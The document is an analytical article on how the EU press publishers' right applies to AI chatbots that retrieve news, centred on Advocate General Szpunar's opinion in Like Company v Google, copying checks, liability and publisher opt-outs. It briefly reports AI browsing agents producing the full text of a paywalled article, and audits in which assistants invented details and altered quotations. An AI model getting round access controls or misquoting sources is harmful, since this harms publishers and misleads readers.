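This answer almost certainly infringes. Its first 32 words are identical to the article's, which is a third of the whole text and far more than a very short extract. Apart from the length of the bus journey and Varga's remark, the answer supplies nearly everything in the reporter's own sentences. A court is therefore unlikely to be persuaded if the provider argues that some readers would still want the original for those two details.

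A simple automatic check for the longest run of words shared with the article would rank these answers wrongly. The bare facts share a run of five words ("a crack in the hull"), while the close paraphrase shares a run of only three. A filter that blocked long identical passages would catch the near-verbatim copy but miss the paraphrase. To catch the paraphrase, a provider would have to compare the order of events and the choice of details, which is harder to automate and will produce more false alarms.

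The newspaper may also have a claim for making the article available to the public, depending on what other users receive. The provider is probably doing so if most people who ask about the ferry get the close paraphrase or the near-verbatim copy. If one person gets the copy and everyone else gets the bare facts, the newspaper can complain only about that single reproduction.

### Google's side and the publishers' side

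Bonadio and colleagues, who disclose funding from Google in their article, argue that the right does not cover typical RAG summaries. They say a summary falls outside Article 15(1) if it paraphrases an article and uses only very short extracts. They have a good case for the bare facts about the ferry, and Szpunar would agree with them on that point.

Their argument is weaker for the close paraphrase. The exclusion permits very short extracts, which are pieces taken out of a text. That does not imply that a provider may retell a whole article at its original length as long as any identical passages are short. Szpunar does not accept that the exclusions clearly settle the dispute either, since a heading in the opinion describes the use in the case as "not manifestly free" under Article 15(1).

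Like Company, the publisher, says it lost visits and advertising income because the answer was so thorough. A thorough answer can have this effect without using any of an article's form of expression. A site that depends on advertising loses much the same income when readers stay away, whether the answer gave them the reporter's sentences or only the facts.

Szpunar answers that publishers have no monopoly on the news. According to Schrepel, he adds at point 233 that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it. That is a prediction about how readers will behave, and Schrepel found no supporting measurement in the opinion of how often people read chatbot answers instead of the press.

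The legal argument is strong enough without the prediction. If a factual answer infringed because it saved people a visit to the publisher's site, a radio station would also infringe by reporting the ferry closure on its website after reading about it in the paper. Legislators excluded mere facts from the right, and a court could not protect publishers from factual answers without undoing that exclusion.

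Still, publishers are right that this leaves some of their investment unprotected. The expensive part of an investigation is often establishing a single fact, which can take months, and a chatbot can state that fact in one sentence on the day of publication. Szpunar's test protects the way the story is told, which may have taken an afternoon, but not the fact. To keep the fact out of chatbots' answers, a publisher has to restrict access to the article, and that works only until another outlet reports the fact.

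### How closely do AI answers follow their sources?

At the hearing, the reporting judge, Octavia Spineanu-Matei, asked Google whether it acknowledged the risk that a chatbot reproduces memorised text. Courthouse News reported that Google's counsel conceded that statistical systems cannot completely rule this out, but said there was no evidence that the model in this case had reproduced specific articles. He said the model constructs text probabilistically and does not retrieve stored passages. That explanation describes a model working from its training and has little bearing on RAG, where the system puts the passages into the model's input moments before it answers.

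The best-known audits of AI news answers measured accuracy rather than how closely the answers matched the wording of the articles. In *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and had its journalists review the answers. Nineteen percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13 percent of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

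A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details, in 20 percent.

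These figures suggest that the dolphin summary was not an isolated case. They do not show how many answers would infringe, because an answer with a wrong date can still copy an article's structure closely, and an accurate answer can use entirely different wording. The altered quotations are a little more informative, because they show that an assistant may change wording it presents as the source's own. A publisher therefore cannot assume that text in quotation marks is a copy.

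Two older studies looked at copying more directly. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to four AI search services, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human reviewers found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence. The researchers also compared the wording of the answers with the cited pages and found that services with more reliable citations tended to copy or closely paraphrase those pages more. Most of the queries were not about current news, though.

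*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by a version of GPT-3. Reviewers rated the two about equally good, but the model copied more text directly from the articles, while the writers did more rephrasing and condensing. The researchers gave the model the article and asked for a summary, which resembles the final step of RAG, but they did not test a finished news product.

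Companies have replaced all the models in these studies, and newer ones are much better at using their own words when instructed. The old results may still point to a lasting difficulty. The safest way for a model to be accurate about an article is to stay close to its text, but doing so creates the risk of infringement. A provider that reduces invented details by tying answers more tightly to the source should check that it hasn't also made the source's wording more recognisable in those answers.

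Industry averages would be of limited use in court because the test compares particular answers with a particular article. A publisher could gather better evidence by taking fifty of its recent articles, asking the chatbot the questions readers would naturally ask about each one, repeating every question several times from fresh accounts, and having someone compare the answers with the articles. The repetition would show whether a close retelling was a one-off or systematic.

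## Which services are affected, and who is responsible?

Under the Advocate General's proposal, the company that offers a chatbot would usually be responsible for an infringing answer, even though a user asked for it. He wrote his tests for Gemini, but they also apply to any online service that fetches press articles and writes answers from them. They are harder to apply when one company fetches the article and another writes the answer, or when an AI agent reads the page through the user's own subscription.

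### When the provider is responsible

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would hold a provider responsible for acts inherent in its business model and for acts it has not countered credibly and effectively with appropriate measures. Cornelißen describes these measures as the precautions expected of a careful operator.

The words about the business model could refer to any use of press articles or only to uses that infringe. On the first reading, the provider of a chatbot that answers questions about the news would be responsible for every infringing answer, whatever precautions it took, because the chatbot depends on such articles. On the second reading, the words would cover services built on infringement, such as an AI version of 12ft Ladder. That website let people read paywalled articles for free until an American publishers' association had its web host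 remove it in 2025.

The narrower meaning fits the rest of the proposal better, because under the broader one Google's precautions would make no difference and Szpunar would have had no reason to comment on them.

#### The Court's rule for platforms

The wording about measures closely resembles a rule from the 2021 case *YouTube and Cyando* (C-682/18 and C-683/18). A music producer had sued YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting service Cyando, over recordings and books that users had uploaded. The Court held that a platform does not normally make its users' uploads available to the public itself. It does so if it learns of a particular illegal upload and fails to remove it promptly, if it helps select illegal material, or if it knowingly promotes such material. It also does so if it knows, or ought to know, in general that people use its service to share illegal copies,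 and it does not take the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take.

The Court mentioned some of YouTube's measures, including Content ID, software that compares uploads with files from rightholders, and a button for reporting videos. It left the German court to decide whether they were good enough. A stricter rule in Article 17 of Directive 2019/790 now applies to large upload platforms, but the 2021 judgment still matters for other services.

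Publishers can object that a chatbot provider should not benefit from a rule designed for platforms. On YouTube, users choose and upload the videos, whereas with live retrieval the provider's own system selects the article, fetches it and writes the answer. The objection is strongest for the reproduction right, because the Court developed its platform rule for communication to the public. Someone who copies an article normally infringes even if they did not know it was protected.

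The rule suits chatbots in one respect, because nobody can predict every answer they will give. Google's counsel conceded at the hearing that copying is a risk, Courthouse News reported. If a provider had to pay for every rare failure, it could comply only by leaving news out. But after that concession Google can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, so under a rule like the one in *YouTube and Cyando* its defence would depend on its measures to prevent copying. The judges might accept this defence for making available to the public but reject it for reproduction.

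A provider might also try to rely on the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. It protects companies that store material supplied by users, as long as they don't know the material is illegal and act quickly once they do. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the act, a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because it stores users' inputs and the custom versions of ChatGPT they create. Even if that is right, the exemption fits poorly when the provider's model writes an answer from an article the provider's system fetched, because users supplied neither the answer nor the article.

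Arguing that the process is automatic would not help the provider much either. RPC's *The hosting defence*, a law firm's commentary on recent decisions, notes that a platform may be responsible for an algorithm's processing of content if it selects the algorithm's criteria and determines what happens to the content as a result.

#### German courts

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the November 2025 case about song lyrics, OpenAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the answers. The Munich Regional Court disagreed because the prompts were simple and the models had the decisive influence on the content of the answers. OpenAI ran those models, had chosen their training material and was responsible for their design. The court also refused OpenAI a grace period for changing its products.

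The German judgment against OpenAI is stricter than Szpunar's proposal, because it treats OpenAI as the direct infringer and makes it harder for a provider to defend itself by showing that it took precautions. The judgment was open to appeal when delivered, so it did not settle German law. Its reasoning about control would apply even more clearly to live retrieval, where the provider's system selects the article just before answering.

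German courts have reached similar results about false statements. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that competition law can create liability for AI answers, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up. In 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had wrongly linked two publishing companies to fraudulent schemes, according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). These rulings don't interpret the press publishers' right, but they suggest that German judges will be reluctant to accept that the user, or nobody, is responsible for an AI answer.

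### If the user asks for the full text

If a user types "Give me the complete text of this morning's ferry article", Bonadio and colleagues would hold the user responsible for the output. The Court's *VCAST* judgment (C-265/16, 2017) suggests otherwise. VCAST let customers record Italian television programmes in online storage. The customer chose the programme, and VCAST's equipment received the broadcast and recorded it. The Court held that VCAST needed the broadcasters' permission because it gave customers access to the programmes as well as a way to copy them. A chatbot that fetches and reproduces an article likewise gives users access to it and a way to copy it.

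Such a request is also the easiest kind to refuse, because the user has said explicitly what they want. A provider whose chatbot regularly complied with such requests would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate measures.

If a publisher can obtain a close copy only through contrived prompts, however, the provider can reasonably reply that its measures work for ordinary users. A few such copies would also not show that the chatbot's answers were systematically close to the article. In its American dispute with The New York Times, for example, OpenAI complained in February 2024 that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts and needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT repeat its articles. The prompt about the dolphins was not contrived, since it simply asked for a summary.

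A subscriber might instead paste an article into the chat and ask for a translation. The provider did not retrieve the article, so its role is closer to that of a word processor. The hosting exemption is more plausible, at least for the pasted text, although the provider's model still produces the translation.

### What appropriate measures could be

Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not specify any appropriate measures. Yet according to Schrepel, Szpunar writes at point 238 that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. This falls short of a finding that Google did enough, and the Budapest court can check whether it did. The court should look at the measures Google had in place between June 2023 and May 2024, the period of Like Company's claim, because measures added later could not have prevented the answers in dispute.

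Google responded to the opinion by emphasising its controls for publishers, according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). These controls help publishers that want to leave the service, but they don't limit how closely Gemini follows the articles of those that stay. Google's developer documentation describes a more relevant check, which can stop Gemini mid-answer if the text appears to recite existing material.

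#### Respecting access controls

The simplest measure is to make the fetching program stop when a server refuses its request. It should not retry under a different name or look for the same article in an archive of copied pages.

A search company has an additional problem when publishers let its bot read paywalled articles. In its documentation, Google asks these publishers to tag the paywalled part of the page as not free to access in the page's code. Google can use this tag to recognise paywalled text in its index and keep it out of the model's input. A provider that ignored the tag would have trouble arguing that its measures were credible.

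#### Limiting what the model copies

Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote and limiting the length of copied passages. An instruction is easy to add, but a limit in software is more reliable because models do not always follow instructions. For example, Anthropic's web search tool for developers returned at most 150 characters of source text with each citation, according to the company's 2025 documentation. That limit applied only to the quotations attached to an answer, so the model could still follow the source in the answer itself.

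Limits on copying should also apply to the whole conversation, with a running total for each article. If a chatbot may copy 25 words per answer, a user who asks ten questions about one article could receive 250 words of it, which may be most of a short news item.

A provider could go further and use two models, one to list the facts in an article and another to write the answer from that list without seeing the article. This would remove most of the reporter's wording, and also the order of the story if software rearranged the list. The answer could be less accurate, though, because a fact can lose a qualification such as "police believe". The method would not help a provider that had bypassed a paywall to get the article.

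#### An overlap check

The provider can also compare the answer with its source before showing it. One common way is to count short sequences of words that appear in both. If the check uses sequences of four words, an answer of *n* words contains *n* − 3 of them, and the overlap is

overlap = (sequences in the answer that also occur in the article) / (*n* − 3)

Suppose this is the whole of a short news item:

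The bakery in Mill Street sold its last loaf at noon on Friday. By then the queue had reached the church, and the baker, Imre Balla, was cutting rolls in half so that everyone got something.

A chatbot might give any of these answers:

> **Near copy:** The bakery in Mill Street sold its last loaf on Friday. The queue had reached the church, and the baker was cutting rolls in half so that everyone got something.

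> **Paraphrase:** Mill Street's bakery ran out of bread at midday on Friday. By then the line reached the church, and Imre Balla had begun halving the rolls to give each customer a share.

> **Bare fact:** The bakery in Mill Street ran out of bread on Friday.

Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the check gives these results:

| Answer | Words | Four-word sequences | Also in the article | Overlap |
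|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 30 | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| Paraphrase | 36 | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Bare fact | 11 | 8 | 2 | 25% |

If the provider blocks every answer that scores above 30 percent, it blocks the near copy but not the paraphrase, which gets a perfect score even though it retells the item in the same order and with the same details. Lowering the limit to 20 percent would also block the answer that gives only the bare fact. That answer infringes nothing, but it shares wording with the item because there are few other ways to refer to "the bakery in Mill Street". Any limit low enough to block the paraphrase would block every answer.

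The test can also miss long copied passages in long answers. If a 300-word answer contains 60 consecutive words from one article and nothing else from it, only 57 of its 297 sequences match, so the answer passes with an overlap of 19 percent. The provider should also limit the length of the longest matching passage and compare the answer with each source separately.

Comparing meanings instead of words, for example with embeddings, would flag the paraphrase, but it would also flag accurate factual summaries, because they are supposed to have the same meaning as the article. A second language model could look for a copied sequence of events and details, and people could check a sample of its decisions. This method is slower and more expensive, so a provider might use it only for answers that rely on a single article.

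Since the measures have to be credible, the provider should also be able to show that they work. It could ask its chatbot the same set of news questions every month and record how many answers follow an article too closely, which would give a court better evidence than a statement that the company takes copyright seriously.

#### Handling complaints

In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court held that a notice must contain enough information for the platform to see, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. For a chatbot, a useful notice would include the article's address, the user's question, the answer and the date.

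The provider would have to stop retrieving that article, or restrict the chatbot to giving its headline and a link, until the provider had fixed the problem. Deleting the chatbot's answer would not be enough, because the next person who asks would get a new one.

In the Munich court case about false summaries, the publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the summaries, according to ASIS International, citing Ars Technica. If a provider treated complaints about copying in the same way, a court could reasonably find that the provider had not effectively countered the copying, however good its filters were.

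### The EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit themselves to:

- adopt a copyright policy, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company;
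- collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, which means not circumventing effective technical measures and leaving out sites that EU courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers;
- follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
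- give rightholders a contact point and deal with complaints about breaches of these commitments.

Several of the code's rules resemble the measures above, but they were written for training. The rules on crawling cover the collection of training material, and the rule on answers covers only content the model was trained on. If a chatbot copies an article that its system has just fetched, it is repeating its input, and the code has no specific rule for that.

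A signatory can therefore follow the code's copyright chapter in full and still lack appropriate measures for live retrieval. Signing may help a little as evidence of general diligence. The code applies to model providers, so a company that builds an answer engine on someone else's model may have no commitments under it.

### Six kinds of service

The table applies Szpunar's tests to six common arrangements. Real products often combine several of them.

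| Service | How it gets articles | Main risk | Who would probably be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with web search | Searches when a question seems to need it | Close retelling of the only source | Chatbot provider |
| AI summary on a search page | Uses the search index | The same close retelling shown to many people | Search company |
| Answer engine | Searches for nearly every question | Close retelling, or getting past blocks | Company that runs the engine |
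| Browsing agent for one user | Opens pages in the user's browser | Getting round a paywall | Agent's provider, if the user had no access |
| Company's internal tool | Searches the web for employees | Journalists' copyright | Tool's supplier, and the company under copyright law |
| Developer buying search through an interface | Receives extracts or full pages from a supplier | Text of unknown origin | Supplier for fetching, developer for the answer |

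#### A general chatbot with web search

Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude can all search the web when a question requires it. The main risk is an answer drawn from a single article, because the user named it or because only one site has covered the story.

The provider can detect this situation because it knows which passages went into the model's input. If they all come from one article, the system could give a shorter answer and put the link first. The provider also controls the search, the model's instructions and the display, so there is little doubt that it is responsible.

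#### AI summaries on a search page

A search company decides when to show an AI summary, often without the user having asked for one, so it has little basis for arguing that the user's prompt is responsible. The summaries tend to be short, so they are less likely to replace a long article, but they could still replace a four-sentence news item.

If Google stores a summary and shows it to everyone who types the same query, one close retelling can reach thousands of people. This practice would be much easier to call systematic than chatbot answers that vary from one conversation to the next. Google could reply that search engines have always shown extracts, but those are usually a line or two, while an AI summary can retell the whole page.

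#### An answer engine

Perplexity searches the web for almost every question and presents the result as a finished answer with numbered sources. Its business model involves using other people's pages, but not necessarily infringing uses, since an answer engine can report facts in its own words.

Perplexity's position is weaker when it publishes stories nobody has asked for. In June 2024, Forbes accused Perplexity of closely copying its reporting on a drone project in a page that Perplexity had promoted to its users. Anyone can open such a page at a fixed address, like an ordinary web article, so a publisher would not need to repeat a prompt fifty times to show that the public had access to it.

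#### A browsing agent acting for one user

A browsing agent opens pages and clicks links in a browser for a user. In October 2025, Columbia Journalism Review asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review, and both produced it. The companies' ordinary chatbots responded that they could not open the article because the publisher had blocked their bots.

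The publisher's server had sent the whole text to the browser and covered it with a notice asking the reader to subscribe, so the agent could read the text underneath. It is doubtful whether this kind of paywall is an effective technical measure. The publisher can argue that it works against normal readers, and the provider can argue that the publisher sent the article before asking for payment. A paywall that keeps the text on the server until the reader logs in avoids this dispute.

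If the user has a subscription, the agent has not bypassed any access restriction, and the user's private reading falls outside the press publishers' right. But the agent's provider is a separate company, and page text often passes through its servers. *VCAST* is weaker support for publishers here because the user, not the provider, supplied the access. A short summary for a paying subscriber therefore seems fairly safe under Szpunar's tests. It would be riskier for the provider to keep the text and use it to answer other people's questions.

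#### A company's internal tool

A bank might run a tool that searches the news every morning and writes a briefing for its staff. Informing its own employees probably does not make the bank an information society service provider, so news publishers would have no claim against it under the press publishers' right. The software company that sells the tool as an online service probably is such a provider, at least if its own servers fetch the articles.

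The bank could still infringe the journalists' copyright, which applies to businesses of every kind. Its newspaper subscriptions may also forbid copying articles into AI tools.

If the bank puts the tool on its public website, the bank itself is offering a service. In May 2026, a court in Hamm held a German medical practice responsible for misleading statements by its website's chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). That case was about unfair competition rather than copyright, but a court might well reject a similar defence from a bank that blamed its supplier for a copied article.

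#### A developer buying search through an interface

Many small AI products have no search system of their own, so they send queries to a supplier's programming interface and receive extracts, or sometimes whole pages, for their model to use. The supplier retrieves the articles and the developer's model writes the answer, so each company controls only one of the two steps that matter under Szpunar's tests.

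The developer would be responsible for an answer that retells an article too closely. If the supplier got past a paywall, the supplier made the first unlawful copy, but the developer makes another by putting the text into its model's input. The developer may have no way of knowing that the text came from behind a paywall. Szpunar's rule about measures would help here, because the developer could point to the questions it asked before signing the contract. It should ask whether the supplier's bots stop when a site blocks them, whether the supplier removes paywalled text, and who pays if a publisher sues.

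In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies in New York. It alleged that the data companies had evaded technical barriers to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity had bought data from at least one of them. Reddit is not a press publisher, but a newspaper's articles could reach an AI product by the same route.

### What falls outside the tests

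Rijo notes that the right belongs only to publishers established in the EU. It therefore applies when an American chatbot uses *Le Monde* to answer a reader in Paris, but not when it uses *The Washington Post*, unless an EU company publishes the article. British newspapers do not have the right because the United Kingdom left the EU without adopting it. They gained a different kind of protection in June 2026, when the UK's competition authority required Google to let publishers opt out of its AI summaries, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

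The two-year term runs from 1 January of the year after publication, so all articles published in the same calendar year lose their protection together. Articles from 2024 will lose it on 1 January 2027, while an article from January 2025 will keep it until the end of 2027. A provider could apply looser limits to older articles, but only as far as this right is concerned.

Chatbots retrieve a lot of material that is not a press publication, such as forum posts, encyclopedia entries, company websites and most blogs. The legal definition, which Szpunar sets out in his opinion, does include special interest magazines and material other than text. A recipe or photograph can therefore be part of a press publication if it appears in a food magazine, but normally not if it appears on the cook's own blog.

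The most important limit for providers is authors' own copyright, which Like Company did not invoke. Copyright lasts longer than the press publishers' right, covers work by journalists outside the EU, and applies to every kind of user, including the bank with its internal tool. An answer can also infringe copyright without replacing the article. Copying a single original sentence from a long investigation would be allowed under Szpunar's test, but under *Infopaq* it could be enough to infringe the journalist's copyright.

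## Can publishers refuse, or make AI services pay?

Publishers can refuse AI services more easily than they can make them pay. A newspaper can keep its articles out of most chatbots, but it may lose readers by doing so, and the chatbot can often get the same news from another site. A publisher with exclusive reporting behind a paywall has much more to sell than a small free site like balatonkornyeke.hu.

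### The claim about bargaining power

Szpunar writes at point 235, as Schrepel quotes it, that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers". He reasons that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Publishers that can block scraping and sue over recognisable reuse should therefore be able to sell access.

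Schrepel checked whether the market claims behind this reasoning are sourced. He went through the opinion's numbered points and recorded each one in which Szpunar makes a claim of his own about matters such as prices, licensing, bargaining or traffic, along with any source. A second reader did the same without seeing the first list, and the two lists were then reconciled. The result was 34 claims, 18 of them unsourced. The sources for the rest include legal scholarship, American court rulings, a European Parliament study, and blog posts by Cloudflare and Google. Only one source supplies a figure, a marketing site's estimate of how many searches end without a click, and Szpunar notes that Google disputes it.

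Schrepel accepts that a claim can be right without a source, and a legal opinion does not have to be an economic study. His comparison with competition decisions is a stronger criticism than the missing source. He examined how the European Commission and authorities in France, Germany, Spain and the UK had dealt with negotiations between publishers and Google. According to Schrepel, none had found that publishers can bargain effectively, and Szpunar cites none of their decisions.

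Schrepel's main objection concerns what each side is left with if talks fail. At point 227, Szpunar himself rejects implied consent because blocking Google's shared bots may hurt a site in search, and that reasoning also undermines point 235. A publisher that blocks the bots may lose search readers, while a provider that loses one publisher can turn to another.

A simple model shows how much the outside options matter. Let *v* be what the provider gains from a newspaper's articles compared with its next best source, *h* the loss the newspaper avoids by refusing, and *c* the income it loses by refusing. The newspaper accepts any price above *h* − *c*, and the provider pays any price up to *v*. If they meet halfway,

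price = (*v* + *h* − *c*) / 2

The figures below are invented, in thousands of euros a month.

| Newspaper's situation | *v* | *h* | *c* | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive stories, refusing costs nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Exclusive stories, refusing costs search visits | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Other sites have the same news | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the newspaper gives away articles the provider values because it would lose more by refusing. In the third, refusing does no harm but achieves almost nothing, because the chatbot answers from a rival's report and readers still don't visit the newspaper's site.

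The best reply to Schrepel is that chatbots need fresh news. Natalia Lener-Bobek, the lawyer who commented on the opinion for Rzeczpospolita, expects this need to push chatbot providers to take licences. In her view, AI developers have the advantage in building models, but publishers gain it when companies use those models commercially. A publisher can also sue, and even a provider that expects to win may prefer a licence to years of litigation.

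This reply is stronger for publishers as a group than for any single publisher. A chatbot that lost every news source would be useless for current events, but few users would notice the loss of one local paper. A lawsuit is also a limited threat, because a provider can avoid most of the risk by having its chatbot report bare facts from open pages, which needs no licence under Szpunar's tests. Lener-Bobek herself regards paywalls and other technical barriers as the most effective defence.

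Szpunar took a gloomier view of publishers' bargaining power in July 2025. His opinion in the *Meta* case described a market with a "strong imbalance between platforms and publishers", according to the CJEU. He also thought a right merely to oppose unpaid use might have hurt publishers more than platforms. That case concerned Facebook's owner, and a chatbot company without a social network or search engine has less power over publishers. Point 235 is therefore more convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose bots a newspaper can block without affecting its place in Google Search. How convincing it is for Google depends largely on whether publishers can refuse the company's AI products separately from search.

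### What each control stops

Publishers have several ways to refuse, and none of them covers everything.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open, or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall enforced by the server | Fetching by anyone without access | Bots the publisher lets in, copies on other sites, fewer casual readers |
| Block on bots | Requests from bots the site recognises | Disguised bots; blocking Google's main bot endangers search visibility |
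| Robots.txt rule | Fetching by bots that obey it | Bots that ignore it, including some that act on a user's request |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training and grounding in the Gemini app | Google's AI search features |
| Google's AI search opt-out | Use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The Gemini app; visibility in Google's AI answers |
| New common signal | Training at the companies that honour it | Most live retrieval |

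The AI search opt-out is fairly new. In June 2025, publishers complained to the European Commission that they could not keep their material out of Google's summaries without disappearing from its ordinary search results. The complaint, available from the campaign group Foxglove (2026), describes an older arrangement in which sites gave Google access because its search engine would help people find them. Publishers could already use the nosnippet page tag to keep text out of the summaries, but it also removed the extract under their ordinary search results.

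Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that Google introduced a worldwide opt-out in June 2026 that does not affect ordinary rankings. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of search. Google had decided in May to merge the two into a single AI Search experience. The Gemini app is covered by a separate control, Google-Extended, so a publisher that wants to stay out of both the app and AI search needs both controls.

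These controls partly answer Schrepel. A publisher can now refuse Google's AI products without blocking the bot that brings it readers from search. Refusing is less damaging than point 227 suggests, but as Stanciuc points out, a publisher that opts out may lose visibility in the part of the page people increasingly see first. If its rivals stay in, Google can still answer users' questions from their articles.

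Some research examines how blocking AI crawlers affects publishers, though most of it predates the new opt-out. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the American think tank ICLE, reviews two relevant studies and argues against using competition law to get publishers paid. Riley Grossman and colleagues found that sites blocking Google's AI crawler were less likely to appear in AI Overviews. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found that blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's traffic. An earlier version of their paper put the loss for large publishers at 23 percent of total traffic, or 14 percent counting only human visitors. Publishers choose whether to block, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

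#### The new common signal

At the end of October 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to support a shared line in robots.txt that refuses AI training (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). A publisher could then refuse training by all four with one instruction instead of keeping a separate list of bots for each company.

Reports differ on whether the signal affects live retrieval. Cornelißen writes that it covers only training, but Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover grounding in Gemini. Both could be right, since the signal is generally about training, but Google's existing control already covers both training and grounding. Adding the line may not stop ChatGPT or Claude from opening a publisher's page to answer a user's question.

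The companies are also handling the shared opt-out differently, according to *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026). *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports timelines that range from immediate support to 2027. Rijo reports that, under Microsoft's change, sites now relying on the NoArchive or NoCache page tags to refuse Microsoft's AI uses will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

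### Do AI answers take readers away?

Publishers' complaints and their asking price depend partly on how many readers they lose. The evidence of lost readers is fairly strong for AI summaries in Google Search, mainly in the United States, but much weaker for chatbots like the one in *Like Company*.

The best-known study comes from the Pew Research Center, which analysed March 2025 web browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. About 18 percent of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to a results page with a summary and in 15 percent of visits to one without. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

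Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 it added that total clicks to websites were roughly stable and that their quality had improved, but it did not publish the underlying data. Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search, such as full questions, and people may click less after those searches anyway. Pew's comparison therefore does not show that summaries alone caused the gap between 8 and 15 percent.

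Studies that handle this problem better still find losses. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan estimated that AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, with larger losses for articles on culture than on science. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran a field experiment and also found that the summaries divert traffic from publishers. According to ICLE, they found a smaller increase in searches without a click than industry reports did.

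Some industry figures are less dramatic than they sound. The marketing firm SparkToro estimated in June 2026 that 68 percent of American Google searches ended without a click. But it had put the share at about 59 percent in 2024, before most people saw AI summaries, so most of these searches might have ended without a click anyway. The search software company Ahrefs reported that AI Overviews reduce clicks by 58 percent, but that figure applies only to the top-ranked page in searches that produce a summary, not to a publisher's whole audience.

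#### European figures

Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the measurement company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. The fall was 38 percent in the United States and 17 percent in Europe, where Google introduced AI Overviews later. One would expect this difference if the summaries were partly responsible, but it doesn't prove that they were, because changes in Google's ranking or in people's interest in the news could also have contributed.

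In the UK, the Daily Mail's owner told the competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent for some searches. That figure is the largest fall rather than an average, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Slides from Copenhagen Business School (2025) use the same company's submission to show news publishers' advertising income falling steadily while Google's rose. But advertising had been moving away from newspapers long before AI summaries existed.

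#### Chatbots

ICLE also reports that Zhao and Berman found no clear evidence that news publishers lost traffic after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but did find that traffic declined when AI Overviews arrived. The ChatGPT finding is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless to publishers, because at launch ChatGPT could not search the web and was little use for that day's news.

A study by Qiaoni Shi, Kai Zhu and Kai Gu found that only 5.2 percent of ChatGPT conversations led to a click on an outside link, far below Google's rate. That figure overstates the difference, because many ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with the web. By contrast, Samira Gholami and colleagues found that people who adopted language models later visited a larger number of different websites, and another team found that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit.

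Chatbots may therefore complement the press, as Szpunar suggests at point 233, but nobody has shown this for news. None of these studies separates answers that closely retell an article from those that give only its facts, which is the distinction that matters for infringement.

### What competition law can add

Competition law can cover some conduct that the press publishers' right does not. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, including by imposing unfair prices or terms. A competition authority can investigate whether Google forced publishers to accept AI summaries, even if the summaries contain only facts.

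#### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether AI Overviews and AI Mode use publishers' content without appropriate compensation and "without the possibility for publishers to refuse without losing access to Google Search", according to SiliconANGLE's *EU will investigate Google over how it uses online content* (2025). It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos for AI training and whether Google has access to material that its competitors lack. Google responded that the investigation "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever".

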